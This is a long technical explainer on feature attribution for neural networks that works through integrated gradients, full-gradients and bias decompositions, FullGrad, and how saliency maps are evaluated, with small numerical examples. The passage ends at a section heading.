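The baseline is (0, 0). All three points below lie in the region where f = 3x₁ + x₂.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
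| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The network's weights never change, but integrated gradients rank x₂ first at one point, x₁ first at another, and the two equal in between. From the baseline to (1, 1), the path runs through the region where x₂ has the larger gradient, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 3. Beyond (1, 1), each unit increase in both inputs adds 3 to the score of x₁ and 1 to that of x₂. At (a, a) the scores are therefore 3a − 2 and a + 2, which are equal at a = 2.

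A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that this function is not continuous, so no ReLU network computes it. The example survives the objection. The function

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

is continuous, agrees with the original wherever both inputs are at most 1 or both are greater than 1, and gives the same scores.

The continuous version also provides the best defence of integrated gradients. This function is the sum of a part that contains only x₁ and a part that contains only x₂, and the two scores equal the sizes of these parts. At (1.5, 1.5), setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 3.5, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 2.5. So x₂ has contributed more, even though a small further change to x₁ would have more effect. The scores are counterintuitive, as Srinivas and Fleuret call them, only if they are read as sensitivities, which Sundararajan and colleagues never intended.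 They start from the observation that people blame a cause for an outcome by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause, and they use the baseline to represent its absence.

This defence is weaker when the inputs interact. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Both sets of scores are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other seems somewhat subjective. They favoured the straight path, arguing that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), later papers gave counterexamples to this uniqueness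 claim and found problems in the proof. One problem was its use of results on cost sharing from economics, which do not transfer easily to machine learning.

A pixel's effect on the output depends heavily on other pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which people can still recognize if any single pixel is missing, but much less easily if a whole wheel is. A complete method has to assign each pixel in the wheel a share of the output, even though none of them matters on its own and there is no obvious way to choose the shares.

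Weak dependence also has a drawback. In the continuous example, moving from (0.99, 0.99) to (1.01, 1.01) raises the output from 3.96 to 4.04. The gradient jumps from (1, 3) to (3, 1), while the integrated gradients scores only go from (0.99, 2.97) to (1.03, 3.01). Because of such jumps, another reviewer was not convinced that weak dependence is desirable. This concern matters in practice, because Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives change significantly between two images that look identical to a person.

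### Moving the zero point

Complete maps also depend on what counts as zero. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrate this by adding a constant m to every image and correcting the biases in the first layer to compensate:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every unit then receives the same number as before, so the outputs and input gradients are the same too. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the saliency map should not change either, and call this requirement input invariance.

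The linear model with w = (2, −1) and b = 3 outputs 5 for an image with one white pixel and one black pixel, x = (1, 0), and gradient times input gives (2, 0). Subtracting 1 from every pixel value makes white 0 and black −1, so the image becomes (0, −1). Raising the bias to 4 compensates for the shift and keeps the output at 5, but gradient times input now gives (0, 1). The nonzero score has moved from the white pixel to the black one only because brightness is stored differently.

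Kindermans and colleagues tried the same shift on MNIST. They trained a perceptron with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on pixel values between 0 and 1, then corrected its biases to make a second network for values between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The two networks gave identical maps under the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, a method for finding the input patterns that stimulate the units. Their maps differed under gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gave the same maps for both. SmoothGrad's maps differed between the networks only when those of the method it averaged did.

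Integrated gradients produces this result because a list of zeros is a black image in the original encoding and a white image in the shifted one, so the two maps compare the digit with opposite backgrounds.

A shift need not be the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkered pattern to all the images, and the pattern then appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline. For their most striking example, they drew a cat by hand and computed the shift that would make it appear in the map of one particular digit. If s is the desired map, the shift is

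m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x

with the division done pixel by pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the shifted image x + m then gives exactly s. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with both baselines. It did not appear in those from PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, and a constant shift does not alter a covariance.

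This is less damaging to integrated gradients than it looks. The "black" baseline in the checkered and cat experiments was a uniform image at the lowest pixel value, which no longer represents a black picture after the shift. Adding m to the baseline as well leaves x − x₀ and all the gradients along the path unchanged, so the map stays the same for any m. The experiments therefore show that the baseline has to go through the same processing as the images. A user who forgets this can't tell from the finished map. Gradient times input has no explicit baseline to correct, so its dependence on the encoding is inherent. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data first, but note that this helps only against the transformations it undoes.

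The shift also moves part of the output from w·x to the constant b, so the share of a prediction attributed to b depends partly on which colour the programmer stored as zero.

### What a user can infer from the scores

A complete map has to change within a linear region. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, it also does not tell a user how the network behaves there. The theorem covers methods that are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to a difference in outputs, and linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

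The idea is visible with a single input. Compare two functions at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

- f(x) = x/2
- g(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in each case, even though f is rising at x = 2 and g is falling. If a user who sees this score concludes with probability p that the function is rising, the user is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the map and tossed a weighted coin. With more inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the theorem also relies on linearity.

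Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several tasks: describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features (such as the snow behind the wolf), and algorithmic recourse, where someone wants to know what to change to get a different decision. It is a worst-case result, and trained networks might have behaved better than g. In the paper's experiments, however, integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then test it directly by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can beat much more complicated attribution methods.

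The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradient is 1/2 for f and −1 for g, so it correctly shows that f rises and g falls, but this may hold only at the point itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of possible functions to a less complex set. If we know only that the function is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the function has small gradients and little curvature, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

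A ReLU network does have such a neighbourhood, the linear region, and weak dependence means that the map is valid throughout it. But the map does not show how far the region extends, so a user cannot tell from a gradient map whether it would still apply if a few pixels changed by one grey level. Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to future research, though they note that their result fits the observation that robust networks have more readable gradients.

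Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. The proof has been verified in Lean, a proof checker, and its core assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. Adding the biases to a map would not help, because the problem comes from having to choose between these models.

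*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as unsurprising, because it essentially shows that a linear summary cannot capture a function with many linear pieces. The paper instead proves that scores for individual features fail even for extremely simple functions, as long as these have one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, so that a bicycle wheel could get a high score even if none of its pixels would.

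## Full-gradients: splitting the output between inputs and biases

Inside a linear region, a ReLU network computes f(x) = w·x + b, and the gradient gives w but not b. Srinivas and Fleuret include b and divide it among the network's individual biases. The input-gradient and these bias terms together are the full-gradients, and combining them with the input gives the exact output. The proof depends on how scaling the input changes a ReLU network's output.

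### The scaling property

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number k multiplies its output by k, because max(0, kz) = k · max(0, z). Weighted sums, average pooling and max-pooling behave in the same way. In a network without biases, the factor k therefore passes through every layer:

f(kx) = k f(x) for every k > 0

Doubling every pixel value, for example, doubles every logit. Now differentiate both sides with respect to k. The left side gives ∇f(kx)·x and the right side gives f(x), so at k = 1

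f(x) = ∇f(x)·x = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input is therefore complete for a network without biases. (Srinivas and Fleuret use k = 1 + ε and a first-order Taylor expansion, which is equivalent.) The formula holds wherever the gradient exists, which is everywhere except at some borders between linear regions.

For example, let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and f = 2h₁ − h₂. At (2, 1) the output is 5 and the gradient is (1, 3). The dot product of the input and the gradient is 2 · 1 + 1 · 3 = 5, which equals the output. At (4, 2) the gradient is the same and the output is 10.

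### Treating biases as inputs

In a network with biases, scaling the image alone no longer scales the output, because the biases stay the same. The property returns if the biases grow along with the image. To show this, Srinivas and Fleuret replace each bias bⱼ with an extra input uⱼ that always equals 1 and reaches its unit through a connection of weight bⱼ. The new network has no biases, so

f = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ · ∂f/∂uⱼ

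The unit receives bⱼuⱼ, so at uⱼ = 1 the derivative with respect to uⱼ is bⱼ times the derivative with respect to the bias. This gives the full-gradient identity:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is the input part of the output, and each term of the second sum is the part of one bias.

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) reaches the same identity by writing each ReLU as a matrix of zeros and ones. For the three-layer network described at the start, the region's constant b is W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃. The factor multiplying each list of biases is the derivative of f with respect to those biases, so the bias parts add up to b.

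Giving credit to biases was not entirely new. A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed to earlier work, including a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, which had shown that basic LRP reduces to gradient times input when the biases count as inputs. The reviewer thought the new step was the extension to other sources of constants, described below.

### A worked network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and three biases:

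- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)
- f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

At (2, 1), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1.5, so the output is 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. Both units are active, so the gradient is 2 · (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3). The derivatives with respect to the three biases are 2, −1 and 1. Multiplying each by its bias gives −2, −0.5 and 0.5.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Input part | Part of the bias in h₁ | Part of the bias in h₂ | Part of the last bias |
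| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 3) | 5 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | (1, 3) | 6 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 6.5 | (2, 2) | 8 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two points lie in the same linear region, and the third lies in a region where h₂ is inactive. In each row, the input part and the three bias parts add up to the output.

If we raise the last bias from 0.5 to 100, the output at (2, 1) rises from 3 to 102.5, but the gradient is still (1, 3). Changing a hidden bias affects the gradient only if it switches a unit on or off. If we change the bias in h₁ from −1 to −0.9, the output rises from 3 to 3.2 and the gradient stays the same. If we change it to −4, the unit becomes inactive and the gradient becomes (−1, 1). Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that input-gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution all fail the weight test if one randomizes only the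 last bias. The full-gradients do change, because the part assigned to the last bias goes from 0.5 to 100.

### Biases that are not parameters

Many constants in a network come from something other than a bias parameter. Srinivas and Fleuret call them implicit biases, and their main example is batch normalization, a layer that standardizes each channel and then rescales it. At test time, it uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, together with a learned scale γ and shift β:

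y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ)

When its mean and standard deviation are fixed, a batch-normalization layer multiplies its input by a number and adds a constant, so the identity applies if the constant is counted as a bias. For example, with γ = 2, σ = 4, μ = 6 and β = 1, the layer computes y = 0.5z − 2. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, so the layer is not a fixed linear function. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks.

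One can also merge a batch normalization layer with the convolution before it without changing any output. The total explained stays the same, but its division among the biases can change. For example, if the convolution's own bias contributes 3 and the normalization constant contributes −2, the merged layer has a single bias that contributes 1. Adding the signed contributions gives 1 either way, but adding their absolute values gives 5 before the merge and 1 after it.

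Smooth activation functions also leave a constant behind. Srinivas and Fleuret approximate such a function σ near the current value z by a straight line:

σ(z) = σ′(z) · z + b_σ, so b_σ = σ(z) − z · σ′(z)

For ReLU, b_σ is zero. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU given by log(1 + exp(z)), it is 0.69 at z = 0, 0.37 at z = 2 and nearly zero at z = 10. This implicit bias changes with the image, so it is not a constant in the usual sense. Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as any quantity that the input-gradient leaves unaccounted for, so the parts add up to the output for any differentiable function. For smooth networks, completeness is therefore little evidence that the explanation is good.

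### How much of the output goes to the biases

Chen, Saporta and colleagues (2019), in *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*, keep the constant of the linear region as a single number, which they compute with one backward pass by subtracting the input part from the logit. Across three networks and 300 photographs, the constant counted from the early layers was about 0.6 to 1 times the class score. It was larger in the two networks with batch normalization than in the one without.

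Chen and colleagues interpret a large constant as a sign that the network is robust to small changes in the image. This does not follow, because the response to a small change depends on w. When the last bias of the worked network is 100, the biases account for 97.5 of the output of 102.5, but raising x₁ by 1 still adds 1 to the output.

The same decomposition can start at any layer. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, treats the activations of a hidden layer as the input and counts only the biases above it. A network with L layers of biases then has L + 1 complete decompositions. The worked network has two such layers, the hidden units and the output, so at (2, 1) there are three:

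- 5 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, starting from the input
- 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3, starting from the hidden units
- 3 = 3, starting from the output itself, which has no biases above it

Completeness gives no reason to prefer splitting the output at one layer rather than another. When a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a gazelle a logit of 18.3, the activations' contributions summed to a negative number at many layers, so the biases above those layers contributed more than 18.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that biases can contribute this much partly because few ReLUs are active in deep layers, which makes the gradient that reaches the input small.

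### How both properties hold

No continuous saliency map can be both weakly dependent and complete, because it has one number too few. Full-gradients avoid this limit by having D + F numbers for D inputs and F biases. In the worked network, the five numbers are 1, 3, −2, −0.5 and 0.5. They are the same at (2, 1) and (3, 1) because the derivatives with respect to the inputs and biases depend only on which units are active. Together with the input, they also determine the output, which is 3 at the first point and 4 at the second. The full-gradients contain the gradient itself rather than gradient times input, which would change from (2, 3) to (3, 3) between the two points.

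Srinivas and Fleuret's definition of weak dependence also requires the map to depend only on w and b. Full-gradients do not quite meet this condition, because different biases can produce the same b. The pair (w, b) meets it fully and is also complete, so weak dependence and completeness can be reconciled without dividing b. The purpose of dividing b is to show where in the network this constant comes from.

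Srinivas and Fleuret also use the biases to deal with saturation, where an output has stopped responding to an input. Their example is f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, the same function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against the plain gradient.

| x | Output | Input part | Part of a | Part of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

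At x = 2 the unit is inactive, so full-gradients assign the whole output to a. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assign it all to x instead. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to credit the parameters because the result then does not depend on a baseline. But the full-gradients at x = 2 do not show that the output rose from 0 at x = 0 to 1 because x increased. The two rows together hint at this, since the part assigned to b changes from −1 to 0, but a user who explains a single image sees only one row.

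Full-gradients can also give very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs. A reviewer gave the example of a unit with a threshold, such as ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and both parts are zero. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the input part is 10.1 and the bias part is −10. These two large parts are a poor guide to the small output they add up to.

### Do they change exactly when the function does?

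Srinivas and Fleuret claim that full-gradients respond to every parameter that affects the function, in the sense that the derivative of the full-gradients with respect to a parameter is zero if and only if the derivative of f is zero. One direction follows from the identity, because the full-gradients determine f(x) for a fixed input, so if f(x) changes, at least one of them must change too. This direction holds for large changes as well as small ones, and it is the one that matters for the randomization tests.

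The other direction is false at individual inputs. Consider

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁ with b₀ > 0

At x = 0 the output is w₁b₀ + b₁, which doesn't depend on w₀. But the gradient is w₁w₀, so changing w₀ from 1 to 2 doubles it. Similarly, in any fully connected network whose inputs represent black as zero, the first-layer weights attached to a black pixel affect that pixel's gradient but not the output for that image. This applies to nearly 80% of the pixels in MNIST.

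This failure is harmless because the function has changed near x = 0, and a gradient should reflect that change. One could make the claim hold by taking "the function" to mean the outputs for all inputs rather than for one. The gradient would then satisfy the claim, since two identical functions have the same gradient, but the bias parts would not.

### Same function, different credit

To see this, move the last bias of the worked network into a new hidden unit:

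- h₃ = ReLU(0 · x₁ + 0 · x₂ + 0.5)
- f = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃

The new unit always outputs 0.5, so the network's outputs don't change. But the part of 0.5 now belongs to a hidden bias, and the last bias, now zero, has a part of zero. We could also set the bias of h₃ to 100 and the last bias to −99.5. The function would still be the same, but the two largest bias parts would be 100 and −99.5. So the function does not determine the size of a bias part, and a large part doesn't necessarily mean that the bias matters much.

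Such pairs can be useful in a network. Grabska-Barwińska notes that a ReLU can pass on a negative number if a large bias is added before it and subtracted afterwards. For example, ReLU(x + 5) − 5 equals x for every x above −5, and its bias parts are 5 and −5.

Some rewritings do not have this effect. If we double the weights and bias leading into h₁ and halve the weight leading out of it, the bias becomes −2 and its derivative becomes 1, so the bias's part of the output is still −2.

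Full-gradients therefore violate implementation invariance, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers suspected. Sundararajan and colleagues justify requiring it by noting that training can produce different parameters for the same function, depending for example on the random starting weights. They consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for such reasons.

Only the division of the constant among the biases violates the axiom, since the gradient and the total of the bias parts depend only on the function. The axiom also concerns credit given to input features, whereas the bias parts give credit to components of the network, which two implementations need not share. Knowing which layer supplies the constant may be useful to someone studying one particular network. But the individual bias parts are harder to use as evidence of what function the network has learned, because they also depend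 on the implementation, and there is no way to tell from a single part how much of it is due to the function.

### Dividing the biases among the pixels

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, also start from the constant b, but they distribute it over the pixels. They argue that it carries information about the class, since a network for small photographs that kept only b still classified 62.2% of them correctly. Their method, bias backpropagation, begins at the output and repeats three steps in each layer:

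1. Each unit takes the bias credit it has received from above.
2. It adds the part of its own bias.
3. It divides the total among the units that feed into it.

The shares at each unit add up to 1, so the pixels' scores add up to exactly b. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes propose three ways to choose the shares. In the first, the bias compensates for the weighted inputs. A negative bias suggests that the positive contributions were too large, so they receive more of it, and a positive bias goes mainly to the negative contributions. If input q contributes c_q to the unit, its share is proportional to

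exp(−sign(bias) · c_q / T)

where T is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments, and inputs with a contribution of zero get nothing.

In the worked network at (2, 1), h₁ contributes 4 to the output and h₂ contributes −1.5. The last bias is positive, so 99.6% of its 0.5 goes to h₂, where it almost cancels the part of −0.5 already there. The −2 at h₁ remains. Its inputs contribute 2 and 1, so x₁ takes 73% and x₂ takes 27%. The results, together with those for (3, 1), are:

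| Input | Gradient times input | Bias credit | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (−1.46, −0.54) | (0.54, 2.46) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (−1.76, −0.24) | (1.24, 2.76) |

The bias credit adds up to −2 at both points, and the combined scores add up to the outputs, 3 and 4. But the bias credit is divided differently among the pixels at the two points, even though both lie in the same linear region. Adding it to gradient times input therefore gives a complete map with one score per pixel, but the map violates weak dependence.

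Any other shares that add up to 1 would recover b, so the exact total is not evidence that the right pixels received the credit. The rule above is also undefined for some units. If a unit's bias is positive and all its inputs are black, the unit is active but every contribution is zero, so the formula for the shares becomes 0/0. The constant unit h₃ has the same problem.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes present the bias maps as complementary to the gradient. On ImageNet, 55% to 59% of the top tenth of pixels in the bias maps were not among those marked by the gradient. If the gradient also marked a tenth of the image, two unrelated maps would have differed in 90% of these pixels, so the maps overlap far more than chance predicts. In one picture, the bias map marked the fire behind a fireguard, while the gradient showed only the guard. The biases of early layers added noise, and those of deeper layers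 emphasized features such as a dog's head.

A test on MNIST provides better evidence. The researchers tried to turn one digit into another by removing pixels according to the difference between the maps for the two digits. The network's scores shifted towards the target digit about as much as with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The bias maps therefore distinguish between classes, which guided backpropagation hardly does.

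### Transformers

The full-gradient identity depends on the output growing in proportion to the inputs and biases. Transformers break this condition because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the image. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, work out what happens to the sum of the input part and the explicit bias parts. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ both satisfy the identity:

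| Operation | Effect of scaling inputs and biases by k | Sum of the parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ + f₂ | grows by k | f |
| f₁ · f₂ | grows by k² | 2f |
| f₁ / f₂ | stays the same | 0 |

The scaling argument gives all three results, because differentiating k²f with respect to k at k = 1 gives 2f, and differentiating a constant gives 0. LayerNorm, which transformers use in place of batch normalization, subtracts the mean of the current activations and divides by their standard deviation. LayerNorm turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), so its gradient times its input is zero, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero.

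Srinivas and Fleuret's definition allows the missing amount to be counted as an implicit bias, but for LayerNorm that bias would be the layer's entire output. If a ReLU network ended with a LayerNorm and a linear layer, the contributions of the pixels and all the earlier biases would sum to zero. The decomposition would still be complete, but it would be almost useless because it would attribute the whole logit to constants near the output.

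Mehri and colleagues instead change only the backward pass, so the model's outputs stay the same. They treat the attention weights, the standard deviation in LayerNorm and the gates of smooth activations as constants. Where two branches are multiplied together, they halve each branch's gradient. On seven transformers, this reduced the average gap between the logit and the sum of the input and bias contributions from 11.0 to 0.0.

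With the gradient halved along both branches of a product, the backward pass no longer computes the true gradient. Take f(x) = x · x at x = 3, where the output is 9. The true gradient is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18. Halving both branches gives 3, and 3 · 3 = 9 matches the output, but a small increase in x still raises the output six times as fast as x. The method is therefore a form of modified backpropagation, and its input component no longer measures the output's sensitivity to the input.

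It produces better maps by the measures Mehri and colleagues chose. In a test that removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, the average score of a variant called FullGrad+ rose from 40.6 to 64.2, compared with 25.4 for random maps. But the gain does not seem to come from completeness. FullGrad+ adds up gradient times activation for every layer, and these sums overlap, so for the worked network at (2, 1) it would give 5 + 2.5 − 2 = 5.5 instead of 3. On one transformer, leaving out the bias terms lowered the scores by less than half a percent, whereas leaving LayerNorm uncorrected lowered them by 9% to 34%. Grabska-Barwińska similarly found that complete decompositions did not give better saliency maps for convolutional networks.

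## FullGrad: from the decomposition to a picture

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the convolutional layers of VGG-16 alone have about 13.5 million bias parts, one for each channel and position. These are too many to inspect one by one, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine them with the input part into one score per pixel, a saliency map they call FullGrad. The combined scores are no longer an exact decomposition, and FullGrad's test results depend heavily on how the parts are combined.

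### A map for every filter

A convolutional filter has a single bias b, but the layer adds it at every position of the image:

zᵢ = (w ∗ x)ᵢ + b

We can treat the b at each position i as a separate bias with the same value. Its contribution to the output is b · ∂f/∂zᵢ, and these contributions form a grid with the same shape as the filter's output. They add up to the single bias's contribution in the full-gradient identity. Since b is the same everywhere, all the variation across the grid comes from the derivative.

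Srinivas and Fleuret interpret each entry of this grid as the importance of a small group of neighbouring pixels, because zᵢ depends only on the pixels within the filter's reach. Their claim that the entry itself depends only on those pixels is slightly too strong, because the derivative ∂f/∂zᵢ also depends on which units are active in the layers above, and those units can receive input from the whole image.

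### What each step discards

The formula for FullGrad is

S(x) = ψ(∇f(x) ⊙ x) + Σₗ Σ_c ψ(bias parts of channel c in layer l)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the sums run over all the convolutional layers and their channels. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation. The rescaling is

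rescale(a) = (a − min a) / (max a − min a)

Here are two channels with four positions each:

| Step | Channel A, bias 0.5 | Channel B, bias 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivatives | (0, 2, −4, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Bias parts | (0, 1, −2, 0) | (0.01, 0, 0, 0.03) |
| Absolute values | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (0.01, 0, 0, 0.03) |
| Rescaled | (0, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0, 1) |

The sum of the two rescaled maps is (0.33, 0.5, 1, 1). The last two positions get the same score, although their bias parts were −2 and 0.03. The bias parts add up to −0.96, but a reader cannot recover this number from the picture.

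Taking absolute values removes the sign, so evidence for the class looks the same as evidence against it. Rescaling removes the magnitude and any amount shared by all positions, so a map of (5, 5, 5, 6) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1).

Rescaling each channel also removes the bias itself. If we raise the bias of channel B from 0.01 to 10 and the derivatives stay the same, the rescaled map is still (0.33, 0, 0, 1), because b multiplies every entry and cancels. Only a bias of exactly zero makes a difference. By the published formula, then, FullGrad is essentially a sum of rescaled gradient maps from all the layers, and the size of the biases has no direct effect on it. (It would have one if we rescaled all the channels of a layer together, because channels with larger biases would then count for more.)

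Enlarging the maps from deep layers makes them look more precise than they are. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, each cell of the 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, but a unit there receives input from a much larger area. A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper worried that adding up the layers' maps position by position ignores this larger area.

The final sum gives every channel the same weight. Srinivas and Fleuret intend this because it lets the channels "vote independently" on each location, and they found that it gave the sharpest maps. But Grabska-Barwińska points out that layers with coarser grids usually have more channels, so the sum favours low resolution. In VGG-16, 3,072 of the 4,224 convolutional channels have a grid of 28 × 28 or smaller. Only one of the sum's 4,225 terms, the input part, has a separate value for each pixel.

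The biases of fully connected layers have no position in the image, so FullGrad leaves them out. Randomizing the last bias therefore does not change the picture, which contains neither that bias nor any derivative that depends on it. Srinivas and Fleuret criticize input-gradients for the same weakness.

Srinivas and Fleuret state that FullGrad is only an approximate summary and has the same limits as any saliency map. FullGrad is not complete, and it lacks weak dependence because its first term multiplies the input gradient by x. Without that multiplication, it would be constant within a linear region.

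Another reviewer asked whether merging batch normalization with the convolution before it changes the explanation. If both have a nonzero constant, their maps for a given channel differ only by a factor, so rescaling makes them identical. The picture contains this map twice before the merge and once after it. If every layer has both constants, merging every pair changes little except the weight of the input part. If only some layers have both, merging halves the weight of those layers.

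The code accompanying the paper, *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (Idiap, 2019), includes two variants. Simple FullGrad leaves out the biases and adds up the layers' gradient maps. Smooth FullGrad keeps the biases and averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. According to Idiap, the research institute where Srinivas and Fleuret worked, neither has a completeness property. If each channel is rescaled separately, leaving out nonzero biases would not change their maps.

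### Removing the least important pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret tried pixel flipping, which blacks out the highest-scoring pixels, on VGG-16. Several methods did about as well as blacking out pixels at random, because scattered black pixels create sharp edges that confuse the network wherever they are. They therefore removed the lowest-scoring pixels instead. If a map correctly identifies the unimportant pixels, removing them should hardly change the output.

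They replaced the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet validation images with black and measured the fractional change in the top class's output from a VGG-16 with batch normalization. FullGrad caused the smallest change among the maps tested, which also included Grad-CAM, the input-gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Random removal served as a control.

A reviewer asked why removing the lowest-scoring pixels would not create edges too. It does, and the number of edges depends on the texture of the map. Blackening a random half of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image leaves about 50,000 pairs of neighbours in which one pixel is black and the other intact, while blackening the left half leaves only 224. Pixels removed according to a smooth map form large connected areas, while those removed according to a grainy gradient map are scattered. FullGrad and Grad-CAM produce smooth maps, which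 gives them an advantage over the other methods regardless of how well they reflect the network's function. Random removal is a poor control for them because it scatters the removed pixels.

Grabska-Barwińska uses a better control, a map that the same method produced for a different image. This map has the same texture but should be wrong about where the important pixels are. The test removes pixels according to each map until the predicted class changes, then compares how much of the image was removed.

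On VGG-16, Grabska-Barwińska compared maps made from each layer's bias parts with maps made from its activations, each multiplied by its gradient. The activation maps did better in every layer. The sum of the activation maps from just the top three layers beat FullGrad, and including the input part made the result worse. For a picture of a gazelle, the bias map of the last convolutional layer was strongest around the border, which looks like an artifact.

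Grabska-Barwińska concludes that FullGrad succeeds because it combines many layers, rather than because the decomposition is exact. The cancellation of the biases also supports this conclusion. However, the version of FullGrad in this comparison sums each layer's channels before taking absolute values. This allows positive and negative parts to cancel and gives large biases more weight, so the result may not hold for the published formula.

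### Removing pixels and retraining

The other test on photographs was remove and retrain, or ROAR. Srinivas and Fleuret removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and trained a new classifier on what was left. Because this classifier learned from images with missing pixels, the artificial edges should not mislead it. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have contained useful information.

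In three runs with a nine-layer VGG network, FullGrad lowered accuracy more than Grad-CAM, input-gradient, integrated gradients and a squared version of SmoothGrad did.

The retrained network, however, is not the one the map is meant to explain. Suppose the original classifier tells wolves from huskies only by the snow. A correct map marks the snow, but once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to use the animals instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a poor score. A map that marks both the snow and the animals would score better, even though it is wrong about the original network. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that retraining can make a network rely on parts of the image that the original did not use. They add that the positions of the missing pixels are also a clue, which could help if, for example, the hole has the shape of the object.

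FullGrad did best on two different tests, one that rewards finding unimportant pixels and another that rewards finding important ones. This is decent evidence that it marks the informative part of a picture, but weaker evidence about what a particular network does with that part.

### The same decomposition with different processing

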